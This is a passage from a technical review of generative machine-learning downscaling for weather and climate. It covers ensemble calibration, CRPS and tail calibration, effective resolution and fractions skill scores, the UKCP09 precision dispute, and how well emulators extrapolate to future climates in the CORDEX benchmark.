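CorrDiff's ensemble beat its own mean on CRPS, but this is limited evidence that its spread is right, because an overconfident ensemble can do the same. If errors are normally distributed, a calibrated ensemble's CRPS is about 29% below the absolute error of its mean. CorrDiff's was about 20% lower for wind and 15% lower for temperature, which suggests too little spread. It was 25% lower for radar, but radar errors are far from normally distributed, so that comparison is rough.

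The direct tests also showed that, for most of the four variables, the spread was too small and the truth often fell above or below all 32 members. This surprised the developers, since diffusion models for ordinary pictures tend to vary too much. They suggested several possible causes, including the noise levels used in training and the large size of the maps.

*China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to a much larger area. For near-surface wind, the U-Net's error was 0.73 m/s, a single generated map's was 1.02 m/s and the ensemble's CRPS was 0.55 m/s. But for the height of the 925 hPa pressure level, less than a kilometre above the sea, the U-Net's error was 2.23 m and the ensemble's CRPS was 2.57 m. The random corrections made the result worse for this variable, so a user would have been better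 off with the U-Net's single smooth map. The test covered only 24 time points, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Where the missing spread goes

*Mind the Residual Gap* (Kim, Soma and Dean) attributes much of the under-dispersion to the two-step design. The U-Net is fitted to the training days, so its errors are smaller on those days than on new ones. The diffusion model learns from the small errors and then has to correct the larger ones. In the extreme case, a U-Net that had memorised where the storm fell on every training day would leave no residual. The diffusion model would learn to add nothing, and on a new day every member would show the same storm in the same place.

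If the U-Net has no average bias on the training days and the diffusion model learns the training residuals perfectly, the theory predicts

ratio = √(M_in / M_out)

where M_in is the mean squared size of the residuals on the training data and M_out is the same for new data. Kim, Soma and Dean measured 0.55 and 4.29 when downscaling winds over the north-eastern United States, which predicts a ratio of 0.36. CorrDiff's measured ratio on this task was 0.32. The close match supports the diagnosis, although the two assumptions can't hold exactly.

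In the same study, a diffusion model without the regression step had a spread-to-error ratio of 0.64, twice CorrDiff's, with nearly the same error. Adding the regression step simplified the diffusion model's task but halved the ensemble's spread.

ReMatch addresses overconfidence, but it needs data that the U-Net has never used. It keeps the year 2020 out of the U-Net's training and measures the U-Net's errors on that year. It then replaces each training residual with a weighted average of 2020 residuals from days with similar coarse weather, and trains the diffusion model on these averages and on the 2020 residuals themselves. It matches the days by optimal transport, which pairs two sets of examples so that the total difference between paired examples is as small as possible. ReMatch raised the mean squared residual in training from 0.55 to 2.19.

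With 12 members on 600 test samples, ReMatch had these effects:

| Method | Error of the mean (RMSE) | Spread-to-error ratio | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrDiff | 1.83 | 0.32 | 1.29 |
| ReMatch with the same type of U-Net | 1.81 | 0.63 | 1.16 |
| ReMatch with a stronger network (SwinIR) | 1.72 | 0.72 | 1.10 |

ReMatch roughly doubled the ratio without making the average less accurate, but the ensembles are still overconfident. Another variant reached a ratio of 0.87, with a slightly larger error than CorrDiff's. ReMatch also works only to the extent that the held-out year resembles the conditions in which people will use the model, and a year from the recent past may not represent the 2070s well.

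### Cheaper repairs and a better-calibrated system

Developers can also add spread without retraining. *Generative Unsupervised Downscaling of Climate Models via Domain Alignment* (2026) tested ten-member ensembles of wind maps against 21 years of data. The rank histogram had a clear U shape. When the researchers multiplied the noise used in sampling by 1.1, the histogram became nearly flat, and with still more noise it became hump-shaped. This adjustment takes almost no extra work, but using one multiplier for all days can only correct the average spread, because it can't add spread on stormy days and remove it on calm ones.

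Training directly on CRPS is another option. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares ten-member ensembles from a diffusion model and a model trained on CRPS. The diffusion ensemble was under-dispersed for many variables and forecast lengths, while the CRPS-trained ensemble had a ratio much closer to 1. For rain and radar reflectivity, though, even the CRPS-trained ensemble had too little spread.

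Calibration also depends on the type of generative model. *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation* (Rampal, Ward-Leikis and colleagues, 2025) compared eight generative models over New Zealand. The GANs were under-dispersed, while the diffusion and flow matching models were better calibrated. Some of these better-calibrated models used a regression step, so that step doesn't always ruin calibration. One possible reason is that they trained on 137 simulated years, against three for CorrDiff, and a longer record is harder for a network to memorise.

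Rain forecasts can be well calibrated. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (Sener, Avati and colleagues, 2026) describes FitzRoy, which forecasts rain over the United States up to 24 hours ahead. Its probabilities matched the observed frequencies at all four rain intensities tested. But FitzRoy produces its probabilities and maps with separate components, and the probability component trains directly on whether each amount of rain occurred, so the result doesn't establish that a set of its generated maps would be calibrated. It does suggest that a developer who needs probabilities for individual locations may do better to train a model to predict them directly than to count storms in generated maps.

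### Uncertainty that the ensemble does not sample

The members of a generated ensemble usually share one trained network, one coarse input and one set of training data, and differ only in the random numbers used. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the thing itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough about it. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) notes that standard diffusion models generally capture only aleatoric uncertainty.

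Some of the missing uncertainty comes from training. Singh and colleagues found that outputs from separately trained copies of a network differed more than repeated outputs from one copy. The coarse input can also be wrong. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) found that two diffusion models were already under-dispersed when their input was coarsened real weather. With input from a climate emulator, the ratio of spread to error fell to 0.229 for eastward wind in both models and was 0.108 for temperature in one. If errors followed a bell curve, a ratio of 0.108 would mean that a nominal 95% range contained the truth about 17% of the time.

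Weather centres account for input error by running the coarse model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues applied their diffusion model separately to each of ten coarse forecasts, so their ensemble included uncertainty about both the large-scale weather and the fine detail. Near the surface, it had a larger spread than the physics-based 30 km ensemble, so generated ensembles are not always narrower than physical ones.

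For a projection of the 2070s, the larger question is which global model to believe. Global models disagree about how much the climate will warm and how the winds will shift, and drawing more samples from one model cannot show this disagreement. Downscaling methods that need little compute make it practical to include many global models. *Dynamical-generative downscaling of climate model ensembles* reports that doing so gave more accurate uncertainty bounds on future regional climate than downscaling a smaller set of global models with physics alone. A research group with a fixed budget should therefore probably add global models before drawing more samples from one.

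The choice of training simulation also matters, because an emulator copies one regional model and another would give different rain. *EnScale* (2025) uses a single network to imitate several regional models. When two of them had the same global input, samples for one model varied more than the two models differed from each other, most clearly for wind.

Systematic differences between regional models matter more for climate statistics than for a single day's map. Random differences between days largely cancel in a 30-year average, but a systematic difference between models does not. If one model makes a valley 5% wetter than another, the gap is hard to see in daily maps but remains in the average that a reservoir designer uses.

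### Extreme days over France

Legasa and colleagues tested whether a generated ensemble is informative about particular days. They used a regional simulation of France and north-east Spain at about 12.5 km, and averaged its large-scale weather to about 150 km as input. The emulators trained on the years 1951 to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario and were tested on 2005 to 2100 under a moderate one. Legasa and colleagues compared four:

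- Asym returns a single map. It is a small U-Net with a training objective designed for rain.
- B-Gamma predicts a probability distribution for each grid point separately.
- ParamDiffusion turns B-Gamma's predictions into coherent maps with a diffusion model.
- CPMGEM is a diffusion model that works directly from the large-scale weather.

Over the whole test period, both diffusion models accurately reproduced the share of dry days, the heaviest 1% of daily amounts and the variation at every spatial scale. They underestimated rainfall averaged over the whole region only on the wettest 3% of days, and by at most about 1 mm.

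The researchers then picked eight days, five of them extreme in some way, and generated 1,000 maps for each day from each generative model. At every grid point, they measured how far the true rainfall was outside the range of the 1,000 values, after averaging each point with its eight neighbours. On ordinary days the truth was almost always inside the range. On the day with the highest rainfall at any single point, it was outside the range by as much as 148.7 mm for Asym, 54.9 mm for CPMGEM and 50.6 mm for ParamDiffusion. None of the emulators consistently covered the most extreme events. On a day of drizzle, the diffusion models produced maps that varied too much.

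Even in a perfect ensemble of 1,000, the truth exceeds every member about once in 1,001 cases, or at about four of the 4,096 grid points on any day. The researchers also chose this day because it had the highest value in 96 simulated years, which makes a miss at that spot much more likely. Selection could easily explain a gap of a few millimetres. A gap of 50 mm is harder to explain, but eight hand-picked days can't show how often the models fall short.

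Legasa and colleagues also object to how researchers usually measure the benefit of diffusion. They cite an earlier study of CPMGEM whose only single-answer baseline was a U-Net trained on squared error, which is known to do badly on rain. They conclude that such comparisons may overstate the benefit. Asym is a stronger baseline. Its error over the whole period was 3.5 mm, against 3.18 mm and 3.29 mm for the averages of 50 maps from CPMGEM and ParamDiffusion. It also captured the heaviest 1% of daily amounts reasonably well. It has about 390,000 adjustable parameters, against CPMGEM's 63 million, and returns a map almost instantly, while a diffusion model takes hours to simulate the full period once.

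The objection reduces the benefit but doesn't remove it. The diffusion models scored better than Asym on all eight days, most clearly on the most extreme ones, and their maps had realistic fine detail that Asym's lacked. Part of the gap in scores arises because the comparison sets the CRPS of an ensemble against the absolute error of a single map. In the four-cell example, that difference alone accounts for 7.5 mm.

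### How a good average hides rare failures

The French emulators had too much spread on drizzly days and too little on some stormy ones, and such errors can cancel in an average. Suppose that on nine days out of ten the spread is 6 mm and the typical error is 5 mm, while on the tenth, stormy day the spread is 10 mm and the error is 14.1 mm. Averaged over all days, the squared spread and the squared error are both about 42.4 mm², so the ratio of spread to error is 1. The ensemble therefore looks well calibrated overall, although its ratio on the stormy days is only 0.71.

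CRPS is also insensitive to rare events. Suppose 200 mm of rain falls on a town on one day in 100, and the other days are dry. By the formula above, with 200 in place of 40, a forecast with the correct 1% probability scores 1.98 mm on average, and a forecast that rules out the flood scores 2.00 mm. A developer would barely notice the difference, and the second forecast's rank histogram would have one extra count in a hundred in its last bar.

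Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, found nearly the same thing in real forecasts. They used 81,548 one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, produced by an under-dispersed 51-member physics-based ensemble. They corrected the forecasts by fitting either a logistic distribution or a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows more for very heavy rain. Both corrections gave good calibration overall. The logistic version was about 1% better on CRPS, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked it, but it badly underestimated heavy rain above 5, 10 and 15 mm. The extreme value version was much more reliable there, although it didn't pass every formal test.

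A different score would not solve this. Under any score that rewards honest probabilities, a forecast can get the extremes wrong and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Allen and colleagues proved that combining several scores doesn't help either.

One proposed test of the extremes has two parts. The first adds up the forecast probabilities of exceeding a high threshold and compares the total with the number of times the threshold was exceeded. The second checks whether the amounts above the threshold were as large as the forecasts implied. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) builds the extremes into training, for example by adding a penalty for errors in the tail. Both approaches need enough extreme cases to count, so the threshold has to be low enough to supply them but high enough that the events are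 still rare.

Errors can still cancel in a total over all days. Allen and colleagues therefore also sort the cases by the information that was available beforehand and test each group separately, much as Meignin and colleagues did with cloud-top temperature. Sorting by what happened would be a mistake. In the four-cell example, a calibrated ensemble gives every cell a 25% chance of flooding, which seems far too low if a researcher looks only at the cells that flooded.

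For the French emulators, that information would be the large-scale weather, such as humidity and wind. Legasa and colleagues have already generated 50 simulations of the whole test period, which would be enough for a first count.

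## Spurious precision and the finest scale that can be trusted

An ensemble can give reliable probabilities for a region but unreliable ones for each town in it, so a planner needs to know the smallest area for which the probabilities are reliable. The grid spacing doesn't show this, because a generative model can fill any grid its developers choose. If the grid is finer than the evidence supports, the output has spurious precision.

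Grid spacing is the distance between neighbouring output values. Effective resolution is the finest scale at which the output varies as much as reality does. The minimum skilful scale is the finest scale at which the output is reliable for the actual case. Suppose the coarse cell in the four-cell example is 100 km wide and each fine cell is 50 km wide. A sampled map then has a grid spacing of 50 km, and its effective resolution is as fine as the grid allows because its storm is as sharp as a real one. But its minimum skilful scale is 100 km, because only the average over all four cells is sure to be right.

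### Reading an effective resolution off a power spectrum

Researchers find a model's effective resolution by dividing the power spectrum of its output by that of the truth at each wavelength. If the model smooths, the ratio is close to 1 at long wavelengths and falls as the wavelength gets shorter. The effective resolution is the wavelength at which the ratio drops below a cut-off.

The cut-off ratio is a convention. *SwAIther-Precip* (2026), which describes a rainfall downscaling system for Switzerland, uses 0.5. Subich and colleagues used 0.75 for GraphCast, the global forecasting network whose training objective they modified, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. *SwAIther-Precip* puts the effective resolution of physics-based weather models at four to eight times their grid spacing.

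GraphCast predicts values at points about 28 km apart. In its five-day forecasts, the ratio fell to 0.75 at wavenumber 32, meaning that 32 waves fit around the Earth. Each wave is then 40,000 km / 32 = 1,250 km long, or about 45 grid spacings.

The modified objective adds up the following over all wavenumbers k:

(√P − √T)² + 2 max(P, T)(1 − C)

P and T are the power in the forecast and in the truth at that wavenumber. C is the coherence, a correlation calculated at each wavenumber, which is 1 if the forecast waves line up with the true ones and 0 if they are unrelated. Ordinary squared error uses √(PT) instead of max(P, T), so a network can reduce its penalty for misplaced waves by shrinking P. With max(P, T), shrinking P below T does not reduce that penalty.

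After retraining, Subich and colleagues reported an effective resolution of 160 km, but they had to measure it differently. The new model smoothed slightly at middling scales and recovered at finer ones, so small changes in a smoothing cut-off would have given very different answers. They instead used the scale at which long forecasts began to have more power than the truth, around wavenumber 250. The earlier figure of 1,250 km is the scale at which the old model had lost a quarter of the true power, while 160 km is the scale at which the new model began to have too much. The new model is clearly sharper, but the ratio of the two figures is not a reliable measure of how much sharper.

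The sharper model was also no better at locating tropical cyclones, though it forecast their strength better. Subich and colleagues write that anyone who uses the phrase "effective resolution" should also ask, "effective at what?" Over the summer of 2022, the sharper model's cyclones were about as strong as those in the reference data, while the original's were too weak, but the two models' position errors were equivalent. Five days ahead, both put Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position.

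### Why the test fails for generative models

For a network trained on squared error, the spectrum carries some information about skill, because the network keeps only as much variation at each scale as it can place correctly. If such a network's output has half the real amplitude at some scale, the correlation between its waves and the real ones at that scale is probably about 0.5.

Generative training breaks this link. Suppose the input explains a quarter of the variance at some scale. The conditional mean then has half the true amplitude and a coherence of 0.5 with the truth. A sample from a perfect generative model has the full amplitude, so it passes the spectral test, but its coherence is only 0.25 because its random part is independent of the random part of the truth. If the input explained nothing at that scale, the sample would still pass the spectral test, but its coherence would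 be zero.

In the global system of Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues, the small-scale power of the downscaled fields matched the target for every variable shown except the height of the 500 hPa pressure level. Yet the input largely determined the fine detail over the Himalayas and barely determined it over the Amazon, a difference that a global spectrum can't show. *Assessing Diffusion and Rectified Flow Models for Multivariate Statistical Climate Downscaling* (2026) found that generative models for the Canary Islands followed the observed temperature spectrum at all wavelengths, and that diffusion models recovered much of the fine variation in rainfall lost by networks that give a single answer, but neither result shows that the detail is in the right place.

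A good ratio can even come from a fault. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting model called Mosaic and two altered versions in which errors raised power at the finest scales back towards the true level. One version compressed the weather onto too coarse an internal grid, which turned features it couldn't represent into false fine detail. GenCast, a diffusion model for global forecasts, has a similar bump in power near the limit of its grid.

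### Measuring skill scale by scale

Coherence is the most direct replacement, and its natural cut-off is 0.5. A forecast with the full variability has the same squared error as the long-term average when its correlation with the truth is 0.5, so a single generated map has a lower squared error than that average only at scales where its coherence is above the cut-off.

Coherence computed over a whole map doesn't show where on the map a model has skill. Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Aware and Spatially-Localised Optimisation of Kilometre-Scale MLWP Models*, instead used wavelets, short wave-like patterns that each cover a limited area. They trained a 1.5 km forecasting model for the UK to match the strength and arrangement of these patterns at each scale.

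Chappell and colleagues then compared the forecasts with surface observations in two ways. At the grid point nearest each station, a version trained on squared error was usually slightly better, especially for rain. When they treated the forecast values in a neighbourhood around each station as an ensemble, the wavelet version was generally better, most clearly for wind. The neighbourhoods were 3, 7 and 11 grid points wide, or roughly 5 to 17 km. The researchers warn that the better neighbourhood scores may also come from more realistic intensities, and so do not prove that the model predicted the right features slightly out of place.

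The fractions skill score (FSS) is the usual neighbourhood test for rain. It reduces the double penalty for a slightly misplaced storm. To calculate it:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 10 mm, and mark every cell that exceeds it in the forecast and in the observations.
2. Around each cell, take a square window and calculate the fraction of marked cells in it, f for the forecast and o for the observations.
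3. Calculate FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / (Σf² + Σo²), where the sums run over all cells.
4. Repeat with wider windows.

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no overlap. Suppose a map has 100 columns of 5 km cells, and heavy rain falls in a single column from north to south. The forecast puts the rain three columns, or 15 km, too far east. Any window w cells wide that includes the rain has a fraction of 1/w. Along any row, w window positions include the forecast rain and w include the observed rain. If w is at least 3, three positions in each set are not in the other, so the score is 1 − (2 × 3)/(2w) = 1 − 3/w.

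| Window width | FSS | FSS of a random forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km (1 cell) | 0 | 0.01 |
| 15 km (3 cells) | 0 | 0.04 |
| 25 km (5 cells) | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 35 km (7 cells) | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 45 km (9 cells) | 0.67 | 0.15 |

By convention, a forecast has useful skill if its score exceeds (1 + p)/2, where p is the observed share of marked cells. Here p is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.505 and the minimum skilful scale is 35 km, a little over twice the displacement. A planner could use this forecast for a 35 km area but not for a single 5 km cell.

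Antonio and Aitchison (2023) argue in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* that the conventional threshold has a weak basis, because its derivation uses one kind of forecast in the numerator and another in the denominator. They propose comparing the score with that of a forecast that places the right number of wet cells at random. The last column of the table uses this standard, by which the displaced rain band is already skilful at 25 km.

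The choice matters much more with real forecasts. Antonio and Aitchison tested forecasts of six-hour rainfall over East Africa against satellite estimates. On 15 March 2019, the forecast passed the conventional threshold at a window width of about 2,000 km, where the forecast and observed fractions were negatively correlated. It beat the random forecast only in windows narrower than about 200 km. On 31 May, it passed the conventional threshold at about 1,500 km and never beat the random forecast. A forecast can therefore have skill at some scales and lose it at larger ones, so plotting the whole curve is safer than reporting a single number. The conventional threshold still works well for estimating how far a forecast has displaced the rain.

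Even a good score at the grid scale applies only to the question it tested. *Boundary-layer scheme selection outweighs microphysics in WRF simulations* (2026) tested twelve versions of a physics-based model on the August 2018 floods in Kerala, India. On a 28 km grid, the best versions were skilful at showing where more than 50 mm fell in a day, but their typical error in the amount was about as large as the average rainfall, 47.79 mm a day. Such a forecast could support a heavy-rain warning for a district, but not an estimate of how much water will reach a reservoir.

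*A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* found that small-scale noise in generated maps can raise the FSS of individual ensemble members at intermediate scales. Scoring the share of members above the threshold in each cell, instead of each member's yes or no, seemed to avoid this. This requires applying the threshold to each member before averaging. In the four-cell example with a 30 mm threshold, averaging the maps first gives 10 mm everywhere, so the storm disappears, while averaging the yes-or-no answers gives the correct 25% in every cell.

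Some researchers choose the scale in advance. Lima and colleagues downscaled forecasts of two Swiss storms to 1 km but calculated the fractions skill score over windows of 15 by 15 cells, because the input had a resolution of about 15 km. That is a sensible lower limit, but some of the forecasts started three weeks before the storm, when global models can rarely locate a thunderstorm within 15 km. Those forecasts may be skilful only at much coarser scales.

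### Coarsening until the numbers hold

A simpler method, which works for any quantity, is to average the output and the observations over larger and larger blocks and calculate the error and the ratio of ensemble spread to error at each block size. The finest reportable scale is the smallest block size at which both are good enough for the decision.

Comparing resolutions this way can show that the fine detail adds no skill. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) sharpened global forecasts from 1.5° (about 170 km) to 0.25° (about 28 km) and compared their probabilistic skill at the two resolutions. The finer forecasts were not systematically better. For humidity, the coarse forecasts were more skilful at every forecast length, because moisture is hard to predict at small scales. GenCast gave a similar result, even though it forecasts directly on the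 fine grid.

The observations have to be independent of the input. In the perfect-model test by Singh and colleagues, all three networks agreed with the truth over 72 km blocks partly because they had received those block averages as input. Coarsening also doesn't always correct overconfidence. The West African rainfall GAN was more overconfident over large boxes than on its fine grid. Averaging tends to cancel the random errors of neighbouring cells, but not the errors they share.

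### Speckle in an Earth system emulator

A November 2026 study, *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, shows both kinds of error. Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari trained a diffusion model to generate daily global maps of rain, temperature, humidity and wind for a given level of warming, on an already coarse grid of 2° (about 220 km). They trained it on output from a conventional climate model, then briefly retrained it on historical output from a high-resolution model so that they could test it against that model's simulations of 2080 to 2100.

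Over all land, the emulator's distribution of daily rain matched the high-resolution model's well, including the heaviest falls. But in its map of the wettest day of the year in each cell, neighbouring cells were randomly too high or too low, a speckle absent from the high-resolution model's map. Bouabid and colleagues estimate that this speckle can shift the extremes in a single land cell by up to 10% in either direction. The emulator had the same speckle before retraining, which suggests that the generative model causes it.

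When Bouabid and colleagues averaged rainfall over larger and larger areas around a place in Nigeria, the emulator's distribution moved closer to that of the high-resolution model. If the speckle is independent from cell to cell, averaging over 25 cells reduces its typical size to a fifth. Bouabid and colleagues still map future ten-year extremes cell by cell, but because of the speckle they limit their numerical analysis to large regions, such as those the IPCC uses.

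Using larger regions does not remove the errors inherited from the conventional climate model. Retraining corrected the amount of extreme rain, but the geographical pattern of its response to warming still came mostly from the climate model. With 3 °C of warming, the emulator's largest increases in ten-year rainfall extremes, over 100 mm a day, are in western and central Africa. Bouabid and colleagues say this may partly reflect the climate model, and an error of that kind could cover a whole region.

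### The dispute over UKCP09

The UK's 2009 climate projections, UKCP09, provoked a well-known argument about this kind of precision. They gave probabilities for changes in local climate up to 2100 on a 25 km grid, fine enough to distinguish London from Oxford, but the underlying global model, HadCM3, had cells about 300 km wide. For central London, one central estimate was a 20 to 30% fall in summer rain under medium emissions.

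The projections depended on a chain of statistical steps. Scientists at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, ran the global model 297 times, mostly in a version with a simplified ocean, while varying 31 uncertain settings. A statistical emulator estimated the results for combinations of settings they hadn't tried. To allow for errors in the model, the scientists measured how far it differed from 12 other climate models and used that as a substitute for how far it differed from the real climate. A regional model then added the 25 km detail.

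Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015), in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, argue that the UKCP09 probabilities are not trustworthy enough for quantitative decisions. Their most serious objection is that climate models share errors, such as mountain ranges that are too low and smooth, which can't be found by comparing the 12 models with each other. The UKCP09 scientists acknowledged this and called their estimate of model error a likely lower bound. Frigg and colleagues reply that the whole distribution could be in the wrong place, in which case widening it a little would not help. The regional model also can't correct large-scale errors in the global model, such as its poor simulation of blocking, the stationary high-pressure systems behind many European droughts and cold spells.

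The UKCP09 reports defended the projections as appropriate for adaptation decisions that people have to make with current knowledge. According to the reports, the models simulated many aspects of global and regional climate with considerable skill, and the probabilities were robust to reasonable changes in the assumptions. An anonymous referee thought that Frigg and colleagues' paper attacked a straw man, because the reports stated their own limitations. Frigg and colleagues answer that the reports also included worked examples on flood management and overheating in buildings, so the numbers were clearly meant for planners to use.

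Other philosophers attacked a more general argument by the same group, which the group calls the hawkmoth effect. It holds that a tiny error in a nonlinear model's equations can ruin its predictions, much as a tiny error in the starting conditions can in the butterfly effect. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, judge most of the group's claims overstated. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, contend that the mathematics doesn't support the effect. They add that the argument, if sound, would apply equally to coarse and fine projections, and would undermine the evidence that people are warming the climate, which also relies on nonlinear models. The group's reply, *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), rejects these criticisms and maintains that errors in a model's structure limit its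 probability forecasts in principle.

The critics are right that a general argument about nonlinear models cannot show that 25 km is too fine, but the objections about shared errors and blocking don't depend on the hawkmoth effect. UKCP09's own reports also contain evidence that model runs that agree on a national trend can disagree about a single city. Three runs of HadCM3 with different starting conditions all gave an upward trend of about 20% in winter rain over England and Wales during the century. Over Birmingham, even after averaging over 30 years, two runs gave increases of about 30% and the third just over 10%. The UKCP09 scientists said that their overall uncertainty included this variability, but Frigg and colleagues could find no explanation of how.

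### Different downscaling, different future

Planners in the United States can choose among roughly a dozen downscaled climate datasets. *Lack of clear standards and usable comparisons of downscaled climate projections* (2025) found that projected rainfall differed substantially between such datasets even when they used the same global model data. How closely the datasets agreed also depended on which global projection they were based on.

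These differences come from choices that a user of a single dataset never sees, such as the observations used for correction and the method for spreading rain over the fine grid, since the climate system and the global model are the same for every dataset. A city that designs its storm drains from one dataset might have chosen a different pipe size with another. When the datasets disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers may use the same observations or similar methods.

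### A rule for reporting

A number should be published at no finer a scale than the smallest one at which the output passes all of these checks. At that scale, the output beats a simple baseline in both amount and position, the ensemble's spread matches its error, and separately trained models or alternative datasets agree closely enough for the decision. A projection of long-term statistics doesn't need to match positions from day to day, but its local frequencies must match the observed ones. The scale depends on the quantity, and may be a few kilometres for temperature in a mountain valley and hundreds of kilometres for extreme rain. The number of digits should be limited in the same way. If two datasets give 140 and 170 mm for the same storm, "143.6 mm" is spurious precision at any grid spacing.

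Finer information can still be useful as a probability, if the probabilities are calibrated at that scale. In the four-cell example, the planner's report would give an average of 10 mm over the 100 km cell and a 25% chance of 40 mm in each 50 km quarter, instead of a map with a storm over C.

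## Generated detail under conditions the model was not trained on

The 25% chance in the planner's report comes from past storms. An engineer designing a drain to last until 2090 needs the chance in 2090, when the climate will probably be warmer than in any year on record. A generative model can produce a map for a day in 2090 that looks as sharp and realistic as one for a day in 2020, so the engineer cannot tell from the map's appearance whether to believe it.

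### Why a link learned from the past can fail

Learned downscaling depends on a link between large-scale and local weather, and a warmer climate can change either the large-scale weather or the link. In the earlier example, a west wind puts the storm over A 70% of the time. If the only change is that west winds become more common, a network that uses the wind will correctly put more storms over A. But suppose that in warmer air storms break out before they reach the mountain, and a west wind puts the storm over A only 40% of the time. The network will still put it there 70% of the time, because it receives the same wind as before.

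Loss of snow cover can cause errors in generated temperatures. A snow-covered Alpine valley stays colder than bare ground would under the same air, because snow reflects sunlight and absorbs heat as it melts. Once the snow has gone, the valley is warmer for the same air a few kilometres up. A network that learned how the two are related in snowy decades will tend to make the valley too cold.

The inputs can also fall outside the range of the training data. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. If the heaviest storms grow at that rate, 3 °C of warming turns a 40 mm storm into a 49 mm one. A network that infers rain from temperature and humidity must then extrapolate, and its output depends on quirks of its design and training instead of on physics.

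Researchers cannot yet check a projection for 2090 against observations. They can train a model on cooler decades and test it on warmer recent ones, but the warming between those periods is much smaller than the warming projected for the end of the century under high emissions.

### Using a simulated future as the truth

The usual substitute is a perfect-model experiment, which treats a physics simulation as the real world. Researchers take a regional climate model's run from the twentieth century to 2100 and train the downscaling model on the simulated past. They then give it the coarse weather of the simulated future, when the climate has changed, and compare its fine maps with the regional model's.

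The main thing to compare is the change between the two periods. If M is a local statistic, such as the temperature of the hottest day of the year averaged over 20 years, then

ΔM = M_future − M_past

and the error is the downscaling model's ΔM minus the simulation's. For rainfall, researchers usually divide ΔM by M_past to get a percentage. A model that is 2 °C too cool in both periods gets the change exactly right, while a model that is perfect in the past can get it badly wrong.

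### Forty configurations in three regions

In June 2026, Rampal and colleagues published the results of this test for the CORDEX benchmark. Thirteen institutions contributed 21 model designs in 40 configurations, from decision trees and small neural networks to U-Nets, GANs, diffusion models and flow matching. The models had to produce daily rainfall and maximum temperature for the European Alps, New Zealand and southern Africa at 20 times the resolution of the weather data they were given.

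The teams trained their models under two conditions. One used only data from 1961–1980, to imitate a method that learns from observations. The other also used data from 2080–2099 under a high-emissions scenario. The organisers tested the models on 1981–2000 and 2041–2060, and withheld the correct maps until the teams had submitted their results so that nobody could tune a model to them.

This table compares the changes from 1981–2000 to 2041–2060, averaged over each region. The true change is the regional model's.

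| Statistic | True change (Alps, southern Africa, New Zealand) | Most models, past data only | Most models, future data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the year | +2.27, +2.74, +2.26 °C | +1.5 to +2.0 °C | Within 0.1 to 0.3 °C of the truth |
| Wettest day of the year | +7.5%, +18.2%, +18.5% | +2% to +8% | About 5 percentage points higher, but usually still too low |

When trained only on past data, nearly all 40 configurations underestimated the warming of the hottest day, typically by 0.3 to 0.8 °C, including the diffusion model that ranked first overall in the benchmark. Averaging the configurations would not remove the error, because even very different methods were wrong in the same direction. If a planner used the spread among the 40 as the range of uncertainty, the true value would fall near the upper edge of that range or above it.

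Adding the future data largely fixed the temperature problem, although one GAN still gave only 1.63 °C for the Alps and 1.43 °C for New Zealand.

Extreme rain was harder to project. One U-Net trained only on past data projected that rainfall on the wettest day would fall by about 2.5% in both southern Africa and New Zealand, where the true change was an increase of about 18%. Among the examples that Rampal and colleagues show, a different GAN came closest, with increases of 13.0% for New Zealand and 23.3% for southern Africa, which is too high. Training with future data helped almost every model, but most still projected too small an increase, particularly in the two regions where the true increase was largest. For a drain in New Zealand designed around a 40 mm day, the true change makes that day 47 mm, while a model that projects a 5% increase gives 42 mm and one that projects 10% gives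 44 mm.

The errors at individual grid points were large, at 11 to 27% with past data only and 10 to 22% with future data. Much of this error is probably due to chance, because the wettest day of each year often depends on a single thunderstorm that the large-scale weather doesn't determine. If rainfall on that day varies by 30% from year to year, a 20-year average is uncertain by about 7%, and the difference between two such averages by nearly 10%. The regional averages are therefore better evidence than the maps, and 20 years of data are too few to interpret a map of changes in extreme rain point by point.

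### What the benchmark can and can't separate

The models trained with future data had 40 years to learn from and the others had 20, so part of the improvement could come from having more data. Rampal and colleagues think this explains only a little of it, because most models did about equally well on 1981–2000 with or without the future data. If the extra years had mattered much, they should have improved results for that period too.

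The results also undermine the usual way of choosing a model, which is to test several on past years they haven't seen and keep the best. For temperature, some models trained only on the past ranked high on the historical test and low on the future one, and others did the reverse. With future data in the training set, the rankings were much more stable. The rankings for rain were stable either way, but they leave out the change in the wettest day because it is so noisy. A model can therefore rank near the top for rain and still underestimate how much the heaviest rain will increase.

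Real projections will probably have larger errors than these. The benchmark's coarse input is an average of the regional model's output, so it retains a faint imprint of the fine-scale weather. Input from a global model lacks this imprint and also has the systematic differences that the benchmark avoids. A method that learns from real observations also depends on which observational dataset its developers chose. This first set of results covers only one global model per region, the same one that supplied the training data.

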